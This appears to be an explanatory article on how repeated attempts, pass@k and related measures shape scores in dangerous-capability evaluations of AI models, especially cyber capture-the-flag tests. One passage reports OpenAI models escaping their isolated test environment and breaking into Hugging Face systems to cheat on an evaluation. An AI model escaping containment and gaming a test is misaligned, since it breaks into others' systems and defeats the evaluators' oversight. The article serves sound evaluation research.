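# Repeated attempts and pass@k in the measurement of dangerous AI capabilities

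## What a dangerous capability test counts as success

In a dangerous capability test, evaluators give an AI model a hazardous task, such as breaking into a computer system, under controlled conditions and record whether the model completes it. Developers run these tests on their own models, and government institutes and academic researchers also run them. They are looking for skills that could help someone cause serious harm, not impressive skills in general. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 explainer from a Washington policy institute, counts a skill as dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. Someone who learns about uranium enrichment from a model, for example, still needs centrifuges. Cybersecurity has fewer physical obstacles because a whole operation can take place online, and much of the work on repeated attempts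 comes from that field.

Testing AI models for dangerous capabilities is a recent practice. According to *FUSE* (2026), Shevlane and colleagues proposed a framework for evaluating extreme risks, which Phuong and colleagues then turned into concrete tests of cyber skills, self-proliferation (whether a model could spread copies of itself) and self-reasoning. Developers now publish such results in system cards, the technical documents that accompany new models.

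The results matter because developers have tied decisions to them. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the published policies of twelve developers. Their shared elements include capability thresholds, meaning levels of skill at which a model would pose severe risk without new protections, and conditions under which the developer would halt a release. For example, in August 2026 OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after internal evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out that its model Astra had "Critical" cyber capability, the higher of the two cyber levels in its safety framework. It still released the model four weeks later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra meets the Critical threshold and that the company strengthened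 its protections for that reason. These protections include stricter isolation of the model and encryption of its saved files, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an association of large developers, recommends judging whether a model has reached a threshold from the combined evidence of several evaluations. The score on each evaluation still depends on what the evaluator counts as a success.

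### One attempt at a capture-the-flag task

The most common cyber test is the capture-the-flag task, a format taken from human competitions. The contestant must find a weakness in a system and exploit it to read a secret string, called the flag. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 of these tasks from four professional-level competitions. Depending on the task, the first human team to solve it took from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours.

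An attempt is one complete run of a model on one task from a fresh start. It begins with a prompt that states the goal, lists some starter files and gives the address of any server that the model may attack. The model then works as an agent. It issues a command, software runs the command on a computer and adds the output to the model's memory, and the model issues its next command. In Cybench, the computer is an isolated Linux machine stocked with security tools. Zhang and colleagues limited the memory to the initial prompt and the last three exchanges.

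The cycle ends when the agent submits an answer or exhausts its per-attempt budget, the limit on tokens, turns, time or money within one attempt. (A token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which language models read and write.) Cybench allowed 15 turns. The evaluator then uses a scorer to decide whether the attempt succeeded. Here the scorer is a simple program that gives 1 if the submitted string matches the answer key or the flag appears in the machine's output, and 0 otherwise. In one task, the agent's copy of the files contains a dummy flag and the real one is on the server, so reading the files is not enough. Zhang and colleagues also wrote a solution script for every task, to make sure that repeated zeros could not come from an unsolvable task. Inspect Evals' *Cybench*, the version in the UK government's evaluation library, scores the whole benchmark as the proportion of challenges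 solved.

Under all-or-nothing scoring, an agent that finds the weakness but gets the last command wrong scores 0, the same as an agent that never got started. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) criticizes this loss of information and proposes partial credit. Zhang and colleagues had already divided their tasks into subtasks with separate answers, and on one task GPT-4o, a model from the time of their study, answered four of five subtask questions correctly. All-or-nothing scoring is still more sensible for judging an attacker who relies on the model alone, because completing four of five steps does not complete the attack. But it will understate how much the model helps a skilled attacker who can supply the fifth step.

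The token budget also affects the result. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint exercise in which government AI institutes ran two unnamed open models on Cybench and on InterCode, an easier set of 79 tasks. They allowed up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, then recalculated the scores for lower limits by counting only the successes reached within each smaller budget. With 125,000 tokens, one model solved over half of InterCode. With 150,000, neither solved much more than 5% of Cybench. Gains flattened out before a million tokens on both sets. One model hit the 2.5 million limit in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, yet doubling the limit to 5 million made almost no difference for it. The other model more often gave up early. A score of 0 can therefore mean that the agent ran out of tokens, wandered without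 making progress, or quit.

A 1 needs some care too. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a model may have met the published solution to a competition task during training. An agent may also get the answer by a route that the evaluator never intended. In July 2026, as CSIS recounts, OpenAI models in a cyber evaluation escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. A scorer that only compares strings would have accepted an answer obtained in this way. (The break-in was, of course, stronger evidence of cyber capability than the test was designed to collect.)

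### Inability and refusal

A model may also score 0 because it declines the task. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and they add filters and monitoring around the models. The concern here is capability, meaning whether the model could do the task if it tried, rather than its willingness or whether the safeguards around it hold.

The two questions need separate tests, because an evaluator can't judge a model's skill from a refusal. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers often run cyber evaluations before they apply any safety measures, to find the model's maximum capability. They then run them again afterwards, to see how much the safeguards reduce that capability, and once more close to release. Refusals were a small problem in Cybench, where Zhang and colleagues saw them rarely and in at most two of their eight models.

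In the exercise that Seah and colleagues describe, "pass" meant different things in different kinds of test. In the tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, a model passed if it refused a malicious request outright. In the cyber tests, it succeeded if it captured the flag. A high score is therefore reassuring in the first kind of test but concerning in the second, so anyone comparing percentages across safety reports has to check which kind of test produced them.

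### Why the same model fails once and succeeds the next time

A model may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so a single attempt can't settle whether it is able to do the task. Outcomes vary mainly because language models generate text by random sampling. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one of them. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the most likely tokens. Each drawn token becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next one, so a small early difference changes the probabilities of everything after it.

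Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this on ordinary programming tasks. They ran twelve combinations of model, agent software and temperature ten times each on 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Pairs of attempts at the same task diverged within the first 1% of the transcript. For example, two attempts by the same model at adding a function to a web framework were identical for the first 93 tokens. In one, the model then planned to search for a particular piece of code, looked in a single file, put the new function in the wrong place and broke the program. In the other, it planned to check the source code generally, looked in the whole directory and solved the task.

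Both of those attempts ran at temperature 0, where the software should always choose the most likely token, so the two transcripts should have matched to the end. But rounding in the arithmetic and the way servers group requests still introduce differences. Lowering the temperature can also reduce the success rate. One of the models solved 31.4% of the tasks at its normal setting and 20.4% at temperature 0 with the same agent software, so some of its successes depended on the randomness.

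Results also vary by chance for reasons outside the model. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists ambiguous task wording, tool errors, timeouts and the scorer among the sources. Matching a string gives the same result every time, so the scorer matters most where no flag exists and a second language model has to judge the outcome. For *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark of agents that use tools, researchers had a judge of this kind grade the same finished attempts three times, and the overall score had a standard deviation of just under one percentage point.

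When the same benchmark's researchers repeated the full test three times with new attempts, the overall scores of two models varied by only 1.21 and 0.70 points, and the ranking stayed the same. But an average over many tasks can hold steady while individual results change, because a lucky success on one task offsets an unlucky failure on another. Seah and colleagues found that over ten attempts per task on InterCode, one model had both successes and failures on 45 of the 79 tasks, and the other on 39. The steady average is enough for ranking models, but someone who wants to carry out a particular attack cares about one particular task, where results vary widely between attempts.

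Some failures, however, seem to be due to more than chance. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, the model Qwen scored 0.80 in one run of an expense task and 0.10 in another, while Doubao scored 0.10 in all three of its runs. *SaaS-Bench* suggests that Doubao may fail the same way every time. Three runs are weak evidence for this, but a consistent failure would matter because more attempts only help a model that can sometimes succeed.

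### Three questions for one set of attempts

Suppose an evaluator makes 200 attempts at a single task, spending $5 on each, and the model captures the flag in two of them. The evaluator can correctly report the same 200 attempts in three ways: the model succeeds in 1% of attempts, it succeeds at least once, and each success costs an average of $500, counting the failures.

Most benchmark scores measure how often a model succeeds. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) describes the method: repeated attempts give an estimate of the success rate on each task, and the score is the average of those rates. To measure whether a model ever succeeds, evaluators can use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts works. Seah and colleagues suggest pass@10 for cases where a single success is enough. The choice of measure can change a result substantially.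 One of the programming agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% in all five. The effect varies. In Cybench, GPT-4o rose from 12.5% with one attempt to 17.5% when the best of three counted, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed at 17.5%.

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) of Google DeepMind argue in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* that the primary cyber risk of advanced AI is a sharp drop in the cost of attack stages that used to require time and expertise. On that view, a success rate matters mainly because of how it affects the attacker's costs.

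The disagreement is sharpest when the success rate is low. A reader who sees that a model succeeds at a hazardous task 1% of the time may reasonably conclude that it is unreliable for that task and that an attacker would do better with other tools. An attacker who can make a thousand attempts might read the figure differently, since they would succeed ten times on average. But repeated attempts help little if the attacker can't tell the ten successes from the 990 failures, if the target locks the account after the third failure, or if the same money could have hired an expert. The developers' own thresholds don't settle the question. OpenAI defines the Critical level by what a model "can" do, which a single success might satisfy, while one of Meta's thresholds, in the Frontier Model Forum's table of six companies, requires "reliable exploitation". None of the definitions in that table gives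 a success rate or a number of attempts.

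## The measures and what each one says

Suppose an evaluator runs a model on four capture-the-flag tasks, ten times each. The model captures the flag in all ten attempts at the first task, three at the second, one at the third and none at the fourth. The evaluator could correctly report a score of 25%, 35%, about 60% or 75% for these forty attempts, depending on the measure.

In these measures, n is the number of attempts the evaluator made on a task (here ten), c is the number that succeeded, and k is the number of attempts a hypothetical attacker has, which can differ from n. Each task also has a true probability of success, p, which nobody observes directly. If a model succeeds three times in ten, p may well be 0.3, but a p of 0.2 or 0.5 could produce the same result.

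### Pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

Pass@1 is the probability that a single attempt succeeds, averaged over the tasks. The evaluator estimates it on each task as c/n. This gives 100%, 30%, 10% and 0% in the example, for an average of 35%.

Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts works, is also an average over the tasks. For one task, the formula follows from the chance of failing every time. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, two attempts both fail with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. In every other case at least one attempt succeeds, so

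pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

*UpSkill* (2026), a paper on training models to give more varied answers, treats pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, as the standard measure for tasks where a program can check the answer. If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of success, five attempts all fail with probability 0.7^5, or 16.8%, so pass@5 is 83.2%.

Pass^k is the probability that all k attempts succeed, which for one task is p^k. If p is 0.3, pass^5 is 0.24%. According to *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, the measure comes from τ-bench, a benchmark of agents that interact with users. A company that wants an agent to process refunds needs it to work every time, so it should look at pass^k. Pass@k matters more to an attacker who can tolerate failed attempts.

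As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of autonomous agents, treats pass@k as an upper bound on a model's performance and pass^k as a lower bound. *APEX-Accounting* (2026), which tests agents on accounting work, plots both for every k from 1 to 8.

In some security tests the model is the target, and then pass^k describes the defender. Aleksandrov, Kochnev and colleagues (2026), in *DUMA-Bench*, count a pass when an agent resists an attack, so their pass^k is the chance that it resists k times in a row. The attacker gets through at least once in all other cases, which makes the attacker's pass@k equal to 1 − pass^k. When a simulated user took part in the interaction, the agents resisted in 58.9% of trials. If every task had that same rate, an agent would resist five times in a row only 7% of the time. (The actual figure would be somewhat higher, because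 some tasks are easier to defend than others.)

### The origin of pass@k in code generation

Pass@k comes from research on whether models can write working programs. Researchers used to compare a model's program with a reference solution, but two programs can look very different and do the same job. Running the program against a set of tests avoids this problem.

*SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) used such tests to score a system that translated pseudocode, a plain-language description of each line of a program, into C++. The system generated up to 100 candidate translations of each line, then tried combinations of them, starting with the most probable, until a program passed a set of public tests. The paper reported the "success rate at B", the share of programs the system got right within B trials. With 100 trials, the best method reached 44.7%, compared with about 25% for the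 system's first choice alone.

These trials were not independent, because the system never tried the same combination twice and the better versions used error messages to avoid lines that had probably caused a failure. The system also had to submit one final program that passed both the public tests and hidden ones, so the original measure required it to recognize a working program as well as find one. *Semantic Scaffolds for Pseudocode-to-Code Generation* (2020), a follow-up on the same data, still described its measure as the share of problems solved within a budget of B attempts.

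*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) called the measure pass@k and credited it to Kulal and colleagues, who had not used that name. The paper introduced Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code, and HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written programming problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems when given one attempt at each, and 70.2% at least once when given 100 attempts at each.

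Besides changing the name, Chen and colleagues used independent answers to the same prompt as their attempts, so the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k applies to them but not to the guided search in *SPoC*. They also objected that running exactly k attempts and checking whether any worked gives a noisy result, because each problem then scores either 0 or 1. Instead, they made 200 attempts per problem and used them to calculate pass@k for every k up to 100.

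The best sampling temperature can depend on the measure. "Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" reports that one model had its highest pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2 and its highest pass@100 at 0.8. A higher temperature produces more varied answers, which helps when only one of them has to be right. An evaluator who tunes a model for single attempts may therefore underestimate what it could do for someone who makes a hundred attempts.

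### Estimating pass@k by counting groups of attempts

The estimator that Chen and colleagues propose estimates pass@5 from ten attempts by using every possible group of five. If the evaluator used only the first five attempts, the result would depend on the order in which the successes came.

On the second task, the model succeeded three times and failed seven times. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a. The evaluator can choose five attempts from ten in C(10, 5) = 252 ways. A group contains no success only if all five of its members come from the seven failures, which happens in C(7, 5) = 21 ways. The other 231 groups contain at least one success, so the estimate is 231/252, or 91.7%. In general,

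estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

If there are fewer than k failures, every group includes at least one success and the estimate is 100%. On the third task, with one success, 126 of the 252 groups contain only failures, so the estimate is 50%. The estimate is 100% for the first task and 0% for the fourth, and the average over the four tasks is 60.4%.

This estimator is unbiased, meaning it gives the right value on average. Before the evaluator runs the test, the chance that all five attempts in any one group will fail is (1 − p)^5. The same holds for each of the 252 groups, so the expected share of groups with no success is also (1 − p)^5. The overlap between groups affects how much the estimate varies from test to test, but not its average. Chen and colleagues prove the same result by summing over every possible number of successes.

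A tempting shortcut is to put c/n into the first formula in place of p. On the second task this gives 1 − 0.7^5, or 83.2%, instead of 91.7%. The reason for the gap is visible in the multiplication. The chance of drawing five different attempts without finding a success is

7/10 × 6/9 × 5/8 × 4/7 × 3/6 = 8.3%

The shortcut raises 7/10 to the fifth power, which gives 16.8%, as if the evaluator put each attempt back after drawing it and could draw the same failure again. An attacker's five attempts are all new, so the shortcut overstates the chance of failure.

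The shortcut is too low on average, even though 83.2% is exactly the pass@5 of a task whose p is 0.3. The evaluator doesn't know p and has only the number of successes to go on. If p is 0.3 and the evaluator repeats the whole test of ten attempts many times, that number will vary around three. The unbiased estimator will average 83.2%, which is correct, while the shortcut will average 76.0%. The shortcut happens to be exactly right when the model succeeds three times, but at most other counts it is below the unbiased estimate. With one success, for example, it gives 41% instead of 50%.

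Chen and colleagues found that some bias remained even when n, the number of attempts, was more than five times k. The bias shrinks as n grows, so when developers choose different values of n, a model can seem better simply because it was given more attempts. *PythonSaga* mentions that the evaluation of one coding model, StarCoder, used 200 attempts per problem for open models and 20 for models available only through a company's servers. The problem arises only when k is greater than 1, because the two methods agree at k = 1.

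For pass^k, the unbiased estimator is the fraction of groups of k attempts in which every attempt succeeded, C(c, k) / C(n, k). The shortcut (c/n)^k errs in the other direction this time, giving too high a value, according to *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. On the second task, three of the 45 possible pairs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 6.7%, while the shortcut gives 9%. Only the first task has at least five successes, so pass^5 for the whole example is 25%.

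| Measure | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass^5 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| pass@1 | 100% | 30% | 10% | 0% | 35% |
| pass@5 | 100% | 91.7% | 50% | 0% | 60.4% |
| Solved at least once in ten attempts | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 75% |

The evaluator has to calculate pass@k for each task first and then average the results. Putting the average success rate of 35% into the formula instead gives 1 − 0.65^5, or 88.4%, far above 60.4%. That calculation treats all four tasks as equally difficult, but extra attempts add nothing on the first task, which the model always solves, and may add nothing on the fourth.

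### "Solved at least once" depends on the evaluator's budget

The last row of the table is the share of tasks with at least one success, which is pass@k with k equal to n, the number of attempts. Only one group of ten can be chosen from ten attempts, so a task scores 100% if any attempt succeeds and 0% otherwise. For eight attempts with c successes, *SALT* (2026), a paper on training methods, likewise gives pass@1 as c/8 and pass@8 as 1 whenever c is above zero.

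The share of tasks solved at least once depends on how many attempts the evaluator makes. Suppose the model has a 2% chance of solving the fourth task on each attempt. The probability of at least one success is 18% with ten attempts and 87% with a hundred. For the same model, an evaluator who makes ten attempts per task would probably report three tasks solved, and one who makes a hundred would probably report all four. The unbiased estimate of pass@5 has the same average for any number of attempts from five up. A statement that a model solved 75% of tasks at least once therefore means little without the number of attempts.

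The evaluator also needs a rule for which attempts count toward n. *ThunderSync* (2026), which reports pass@3 from exactly three attempts per task, restarts the environment and erases the agent's history for each attempt. It allows a replacement attempt only when the computing infrastructure broke down. Mistakes, refusals and exhausted budgets count as failures. Without such a rule, an evaluator could rerun some failures and report a pass@3 based on four or five attempts.

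The choice between these measures can reverse a ranking of current models. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) gave four models eight attempts at each of a set of simulated banking tasks. In 25 of the tasks, a simulated bank manager could supply information and change the instructions during the task. The results on those 25 follow, with pass@8 calculated from the number of tasks each model never solved.

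| Model | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.0% | 72% | 8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 42.5% | 56% | 20% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 36.5% | 76% | 4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 36.5% | 88% | 0% |

Grok solved 22 of the 25 tasks at least once, more than any other model, but solved none every time. GPT-6.1 Sol solved only 14 at least once, but solved five every time. If these were hazardous tasks, Grok would look the least dangerous of the four models by pass^8 and the most dangerous by pass@8. The differences in pass@1 are less informative. Rupawalla judged the comparisons between models inconclusive because there were so few tasks.

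### Majority vote and best-of-n

Pass@k counts a task as solved if any of the k attempts succeeds, even if nobody could tell which one did. Majority vote and best-of-n score a single answer chosen from the attempts, so they apply to someone who has to settle on one.

In a majority vote, the evaluator collects the answers from several attempts and scores only the most common one. *UpSkill* mentions two such measures, plurality@k and consensus@k, as ways to examine how much a model's answers agree. If the correct answer needs more than half of the votes, a task with a p of 0.3 is scored correct in only 16% of five-attempt votes, compared with a pass@5 of 83%. When the correct answer appears less than half the time, adding more attempts makes it less likely to win a majority.

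A looser rule accepts the most common answer even without a majority. Three correct answers in ten can then win if no wrong answer appears as often. In the four-task example, the strict rule applied to all ten attempts gives 25%, while the looser one gives 25% or 50% (leaving ties aside), depending on how many of the wrong answers were the same. Voting also requires correct answers to match exactly, as captured flags do, whereas two working programs may differ in almost every line.

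In best-of-n with selection, the model makes n attempts, some rule picks one, and the evaluator scores only that one. Picking at random gives pass@1 and picking perfectly gives pass@n. In the example, any rule better than chance gives a success rate between 35% and 75%.

Chen and colleagues tested one such rule on Codex-S, a version of Codex trained further on correct functions. Codex-S solved 37.7% of the HumanEval problems with a single attempt, and 77.5% with 100 attempts and unit tests to pick out a working program. When they instead picked the program with the highest average log-probability per token, a measure of how probable the text is under the model, it solved 44.5%. That rule achieved only about a sixth of the gain that was possible with the unit tests. A similar rule, which used the total log-probability instead of the average, could do slightly worse than picking at random.

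Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result of letting an "oracle" that already knows the tests choose among the attempts. A real attacker comes closer to this when the task itself reveals which attempt succeeded. The word "best" in a score's name doesn't show who chose the attempt. *Crypto Accounting Bench* (2026), for example, reports a Best@3, which is the highest partial-credit score among three attempts at each task. It describes this score as a ceiling on capability because only someone with the grading sheet could choose that attempt. Its Pass@3 is stricter because one of the three attempts must earn full marks and meet every mandatory requirement, so an attempt that scores 0.99 fails.

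### Misuses of pass@k in 2026

The estimator produces a score even if an evaluator enters the wrong numbers for n (attempts) and c (successes). *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a mistake of this kind in the scoring of coding agents. An agent submits one program, which passes four of its ten tests. The evaluator enters the tests as if they were attempts, with n = 10 and c = 4, and gets a pass@5 of 97.6%. The same mistake gives 100% to a program that passes two of five tests. Both programs pass 40% of their tests, but a correct program has to pass all of them, so each should be entered as one attempt and no successes.

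The tests of a single program check different requirements, and one bug can make several of them fail, so it is a mistake to count them as separate attempts at writing the program. Counting the steps of an attack as attempts in a cyber evaluation would be the same mistake. An agent that completed four of five steps would get a pass@2 of 100% without completing the attack.

In a simulation by Jiang and colleagues, three artificial agents scored an average of 0.966 under the mistaken method and 0.042 under the correct one. The researchers say that the mistake is current practice. Because they invented the agents and used their own scoring software, the results show how large the error can be but not how common it is.

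Their proposed replacement is called reliability@k. They present it as the chance that a single deliberate attempt succeeds, but it is the usual pass@k estimator applied correctly to whole attempts, so it still gives the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Few people would call an agent reliable if it succeeded once in eight attempts, yet its reliability@5 would be 62.5%. The name would fit pass@1 or pass^k better.

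Other papers stretch the term but say openly that they are doing so. *Beyond Compression* (2026), a study of mathematical reasoning, pools a model's answers to several altered versions of a problem, including translations, and applies the estimator to the whole pool under the name "cross-surface pass@K". The result is the chance that a random selection from the mixed pool contains a correct answer. It can differ a lot from the pass@k of any one version. (Readers who check the formula there should also note that n stands for the number of correct answers.)

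*Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026), a paper on proving mathematical theorems, uses "sequential pass@k" for attempts that build on earlier ones. The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k doesn't apply to these attempts, since the chance of success may change with each one. In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) give retries with feedback a separate name, Seq@K. They say a Seq@K score is well defined only if the evaluator states what feedback the model received, such as a bare verdict of failure, a list of failed tests or a written critique.

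## How success grows with the number of attempts

A single pass@k score describes an attacker who makes k attempts. The curve of pass@k against k shows how much an attacker gains by making more attempts. Some curves keep rising for thousands of attempts, while others are flat from the start.

### Up to 10,000 attempts per problem

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, established the usual shape of this growth on five sets of tasks. GSM8K and MATH contain maths problems, MiniF2F-MATH problems that require formal proofs a program can check, CodeContests problems from programming competitions, and SWE-bench Lite real problems reported in software projects. On the first four sets, two versions of Llama 3 made 10,000 independent attempts at each problem. On SWE-bench Lite, where an attempt is a complete agent run, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct made 250 attempts at each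 problem.

Pass@k rose with more attempts on all five benchmarks that Brown and colleagues tested. DeepSeek solved 15.9% of the SWE-bench Lite problems with one attempt and 56% at least once in 250 attempts. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. Some of the sharpest increases came from very weak models. Gemma-2B's success rate rose from 0.02% to 7.1% on CodeContests over 10,000 attempts, and Pythia-160M's rose from 0.27% to 57% on MATH. But none of the eight Pythia models solved any CodeContests problem, even with 10,000 attempts at each. Brown and colleagues suspect this was because Pythia's training data contained too little code.

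Lucky guesses could account for part of the growth in maths, where the scorer checks only the final answer. The researchers read 105 GSM8K solutions that reached correct answers and judged the reasoning sound in more than 90% of them. On SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the problems have tests that can give different outcomes for the same program, so a model that makes more attempts has more chances to pass by accident. Removing those problems left the results much the same.

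Brown and colleagues found that most of their curves roughly follow the formula

log(pass@k) ≈ −a × k^(−b)

where a and b are positive numbers fitted to each model and set of tasks. As k grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero, so pass@k approaches 100%. The curve that goes through the SWE-bench Lite results for 1 and 250 attempts, for example, has a = 1.84 and b = 0.21. It predicts 26.9% for five attempts, and the measured figure was 29.6%. The formula fits some cases badly, most strikingly the formal proofs.

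With the number of attempts on a logarithmic scale, models from the same family had curves of a similar shape, shifted sideways. If a large model needs ten times as many attempts to go from 20% to 40% success, a smaller model from the same family also needs about ten times as many, but it takes more attempts to reach 20%.

These models are old. The experiments from 2026 described below go up to 4,096 attempts, but with a model of only 1.5 billion parameters. Current models' success rates can rise steeply over a small number of attempts, as Grok 4.7's did in Rupawalla's banking tasks. But the evidence for growth over thousands of attempts comes from models much weaker than those developers now test for dangerous capabilities.

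### Exponential on each task, a power law on average

The formula that Brown and colleagues fitted is puzzling because it implies that the average failure rate falls much more slowly than the failure rate on a single task. On a single task, the failure rate (1 − p)^k falls exponentially, by the same factor with every extra attempt. If p is 1%, an attacker has an even chance of at least one success after 69 attempts and a 95% chance after 299. But when pass@k is close to 100%, −log(pass@k) is almost the same as the failure rate, 1 − pass@k, so the fitted formula makes the average failure rate proportional to k^(−b), which is a power law.

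Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, show that both descriptions are correct. They reanalyzed the data for Pythia on 128 MATH problems and confirmed that the failure rate on each problem fell exponentially. The power law appears only in the average, because tasks differ in difficulty. After k attempts, the model has probably solved most tasks whose success rate per attempt, p, is well above 1/k, so nearly all the remaining failures come from harder tasks. The failure rate on those tasks falls more slowly with further attempts, so the average failure rate also falls more slowly.

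Their theorem says how many very hard tasks it takes to produce a power law. Let f(p) be the density of tasks at each success probability p, so that a high value near zero means many very hard tasks. If, close to p = 0,

f(p) ≈ A × p^(b−1)

for some positive constants A and b, then for large k

−log(pass@k) ≈ A × Γ(b) × k^(−b)

Here Γ is the gamma function, which contributes only a constant that depends on b. If the density of tasks follows a power law near zero, the average failure rate follows a power law in the number of attempts, and the exponents differ by one. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse, that under mild conditions a power law in the average implies a power law in the density of very hard tasks. The smaller b is, the more the tasks are concentrated near zero and the less each extra attempt helps.

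The tasks still unsolved after k attempts are mostly those with p below 1/k. Integrating the density from 0 to 1/k gives their share as (A/b) × k^(−b). This rough estimate has the right exponent, and *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the exact constant by weighting every task by its chance of remaining unsolved, which is close to e^(−kp) when p is small. Substituting z = kp turns the sum over tasks into the integral that defines Γ(b).

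No power law appears if very hard tasks are too rare. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) restates the theorem together with this case, in which the density drops so quickly near zero that the average failure rate falls faster than any power of k. Hughes and colleagues (2024) had found the same power-law growth in success at getting past the safeguards of several models, but a faster rise for one. Schaeffer and colleagues explain the faster rise by that model's lack of very hard cases.

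The exponent therefore depends on both the model and the set of tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that power laws may be common partly because benchmark designers include tasks of varied difficulty, and partly because researchers find neat patterns more interesting. Removing the hardest tasks from a cyber benchmark would make the curve rise faster even if the model stayed the same. The average curve is also of little use to an attacker with one target, whose chance of success follows the exponential formula with the p of that task.

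### Three task sets with the same pass@1

Suppose a model has a pass@1 of 10% on each of three large sets of tasks. In the first set, p is 0.1 for every task. In the second, p follows a Beta distribution with shape parameters 0.5 and 4.5. Its mean is 0.1, but p varies widely between tasks and is below 0.01 for about 23% of them. In the third set, the model solves a tenth of the tasks on every attempt and never solves the rest.

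| Task set | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 | pass@1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.1 for every task | 10% | 65.1% | 99.997% | almost 100% |
| p follows Beta(0.5, 4.5) | 10% | 45.3% | 79.8% | 93.5% |
| p = 1 for a tenth of tasks, 0 for the rest | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

In the first set, seven more attempts always cut the failure rate by about half. The second set follows the theorem. Near zero, the density of a Beta(0.5, 4.5) distribution is proportional to p^(−0.5), so b is 0.5 and the failure rate is roughly 2.06 divided by the square root of k. At k = 100 this gives 20.6%, close to the exact value of 20.2%. Halving the failure rate in this set takes four times as many attempts, so the rate falls to about 10% at 400 attempts and 5% at 1,600. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) gives the general rule that, in the notation used here, each halving takes 2^(1/b) times as many attempts.

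In the third set, extra attempts don't help. The same paper describes a milder version, in which p is exactly zero for some of the tasks and the curve levels off at the share of tasks where it isn't. It can be hard to tell which case a real result belongs to. Pythia's score of zero on CodeContests could mean that p is zero for every problem or that 10,000 attempts were too few.

The first and third sets are the extremes. For a given pass@1, pass@k is highest when all tasks are equally hard and lowest when the model solves each task either always or never. A model with a pass@1 of 10% can therefore have a pass@100 anywhere from 10% to 99.997%. If a report gives only pass@1, a reader can't tell whether an attacker with a hundred attempts could do almost all of a set of hazardous tasks or no more than an attacker with one attempt. The results for each task narrow the range, but *What Fixed-Rollout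 pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that n attempts per task still only partly determine pass@k when k is larger than n.

### How two models' curves can cross

Pass@1 doesn't determine pass@k, so a model that scores higher with one attempt can score lower with more. Suppose a model can use two methods on a set of 100 tasks. Method A always works on 80 of them and never on the other 20, and method B does the reverse. At first, the model picks each method half the time, so p is 0.5 for every task and pass@1 is 50%. After further training, it picks method A 99% of the time. This raises p to 0.99 on the 80 tasks and lowers it to 0.01 on the other 20, and pass@1 rises to 79.4%.

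With three attempts, the original model is already ahead: its pass@3 is 87.5%, compared with 80.6% for the trained model. With ten attempts, the scores are 99.9% and 81.9%. The trained model catches up only after several hundred attempts, which are enough for it to try method B on the 20 neglected tasks.

The general rule depends on the distribution of difficulty. Let F(p) be the share of tasks on which a model's success probability is p or less. The lead of the trained model at k attempts is

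k × ∫ (1 − p)^(k−1) × [F_original(p) − F_trained(p)] dp

with the integral running from 0 to 1. At k = 1 the factor (1 − p)^(k−1) equals 1, so all levels of difficulty count equally. As k grows, the factor shrinks towards zero everywhere except near p = 0, and the hardest tasks decide which model is ahead. Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, proves that the curves cross at most as many times as the difference between the two distributions changes sign. In the example it changes sign once, at p = 0.5, so there is one crossing. Liu also constructs cases with up to six.

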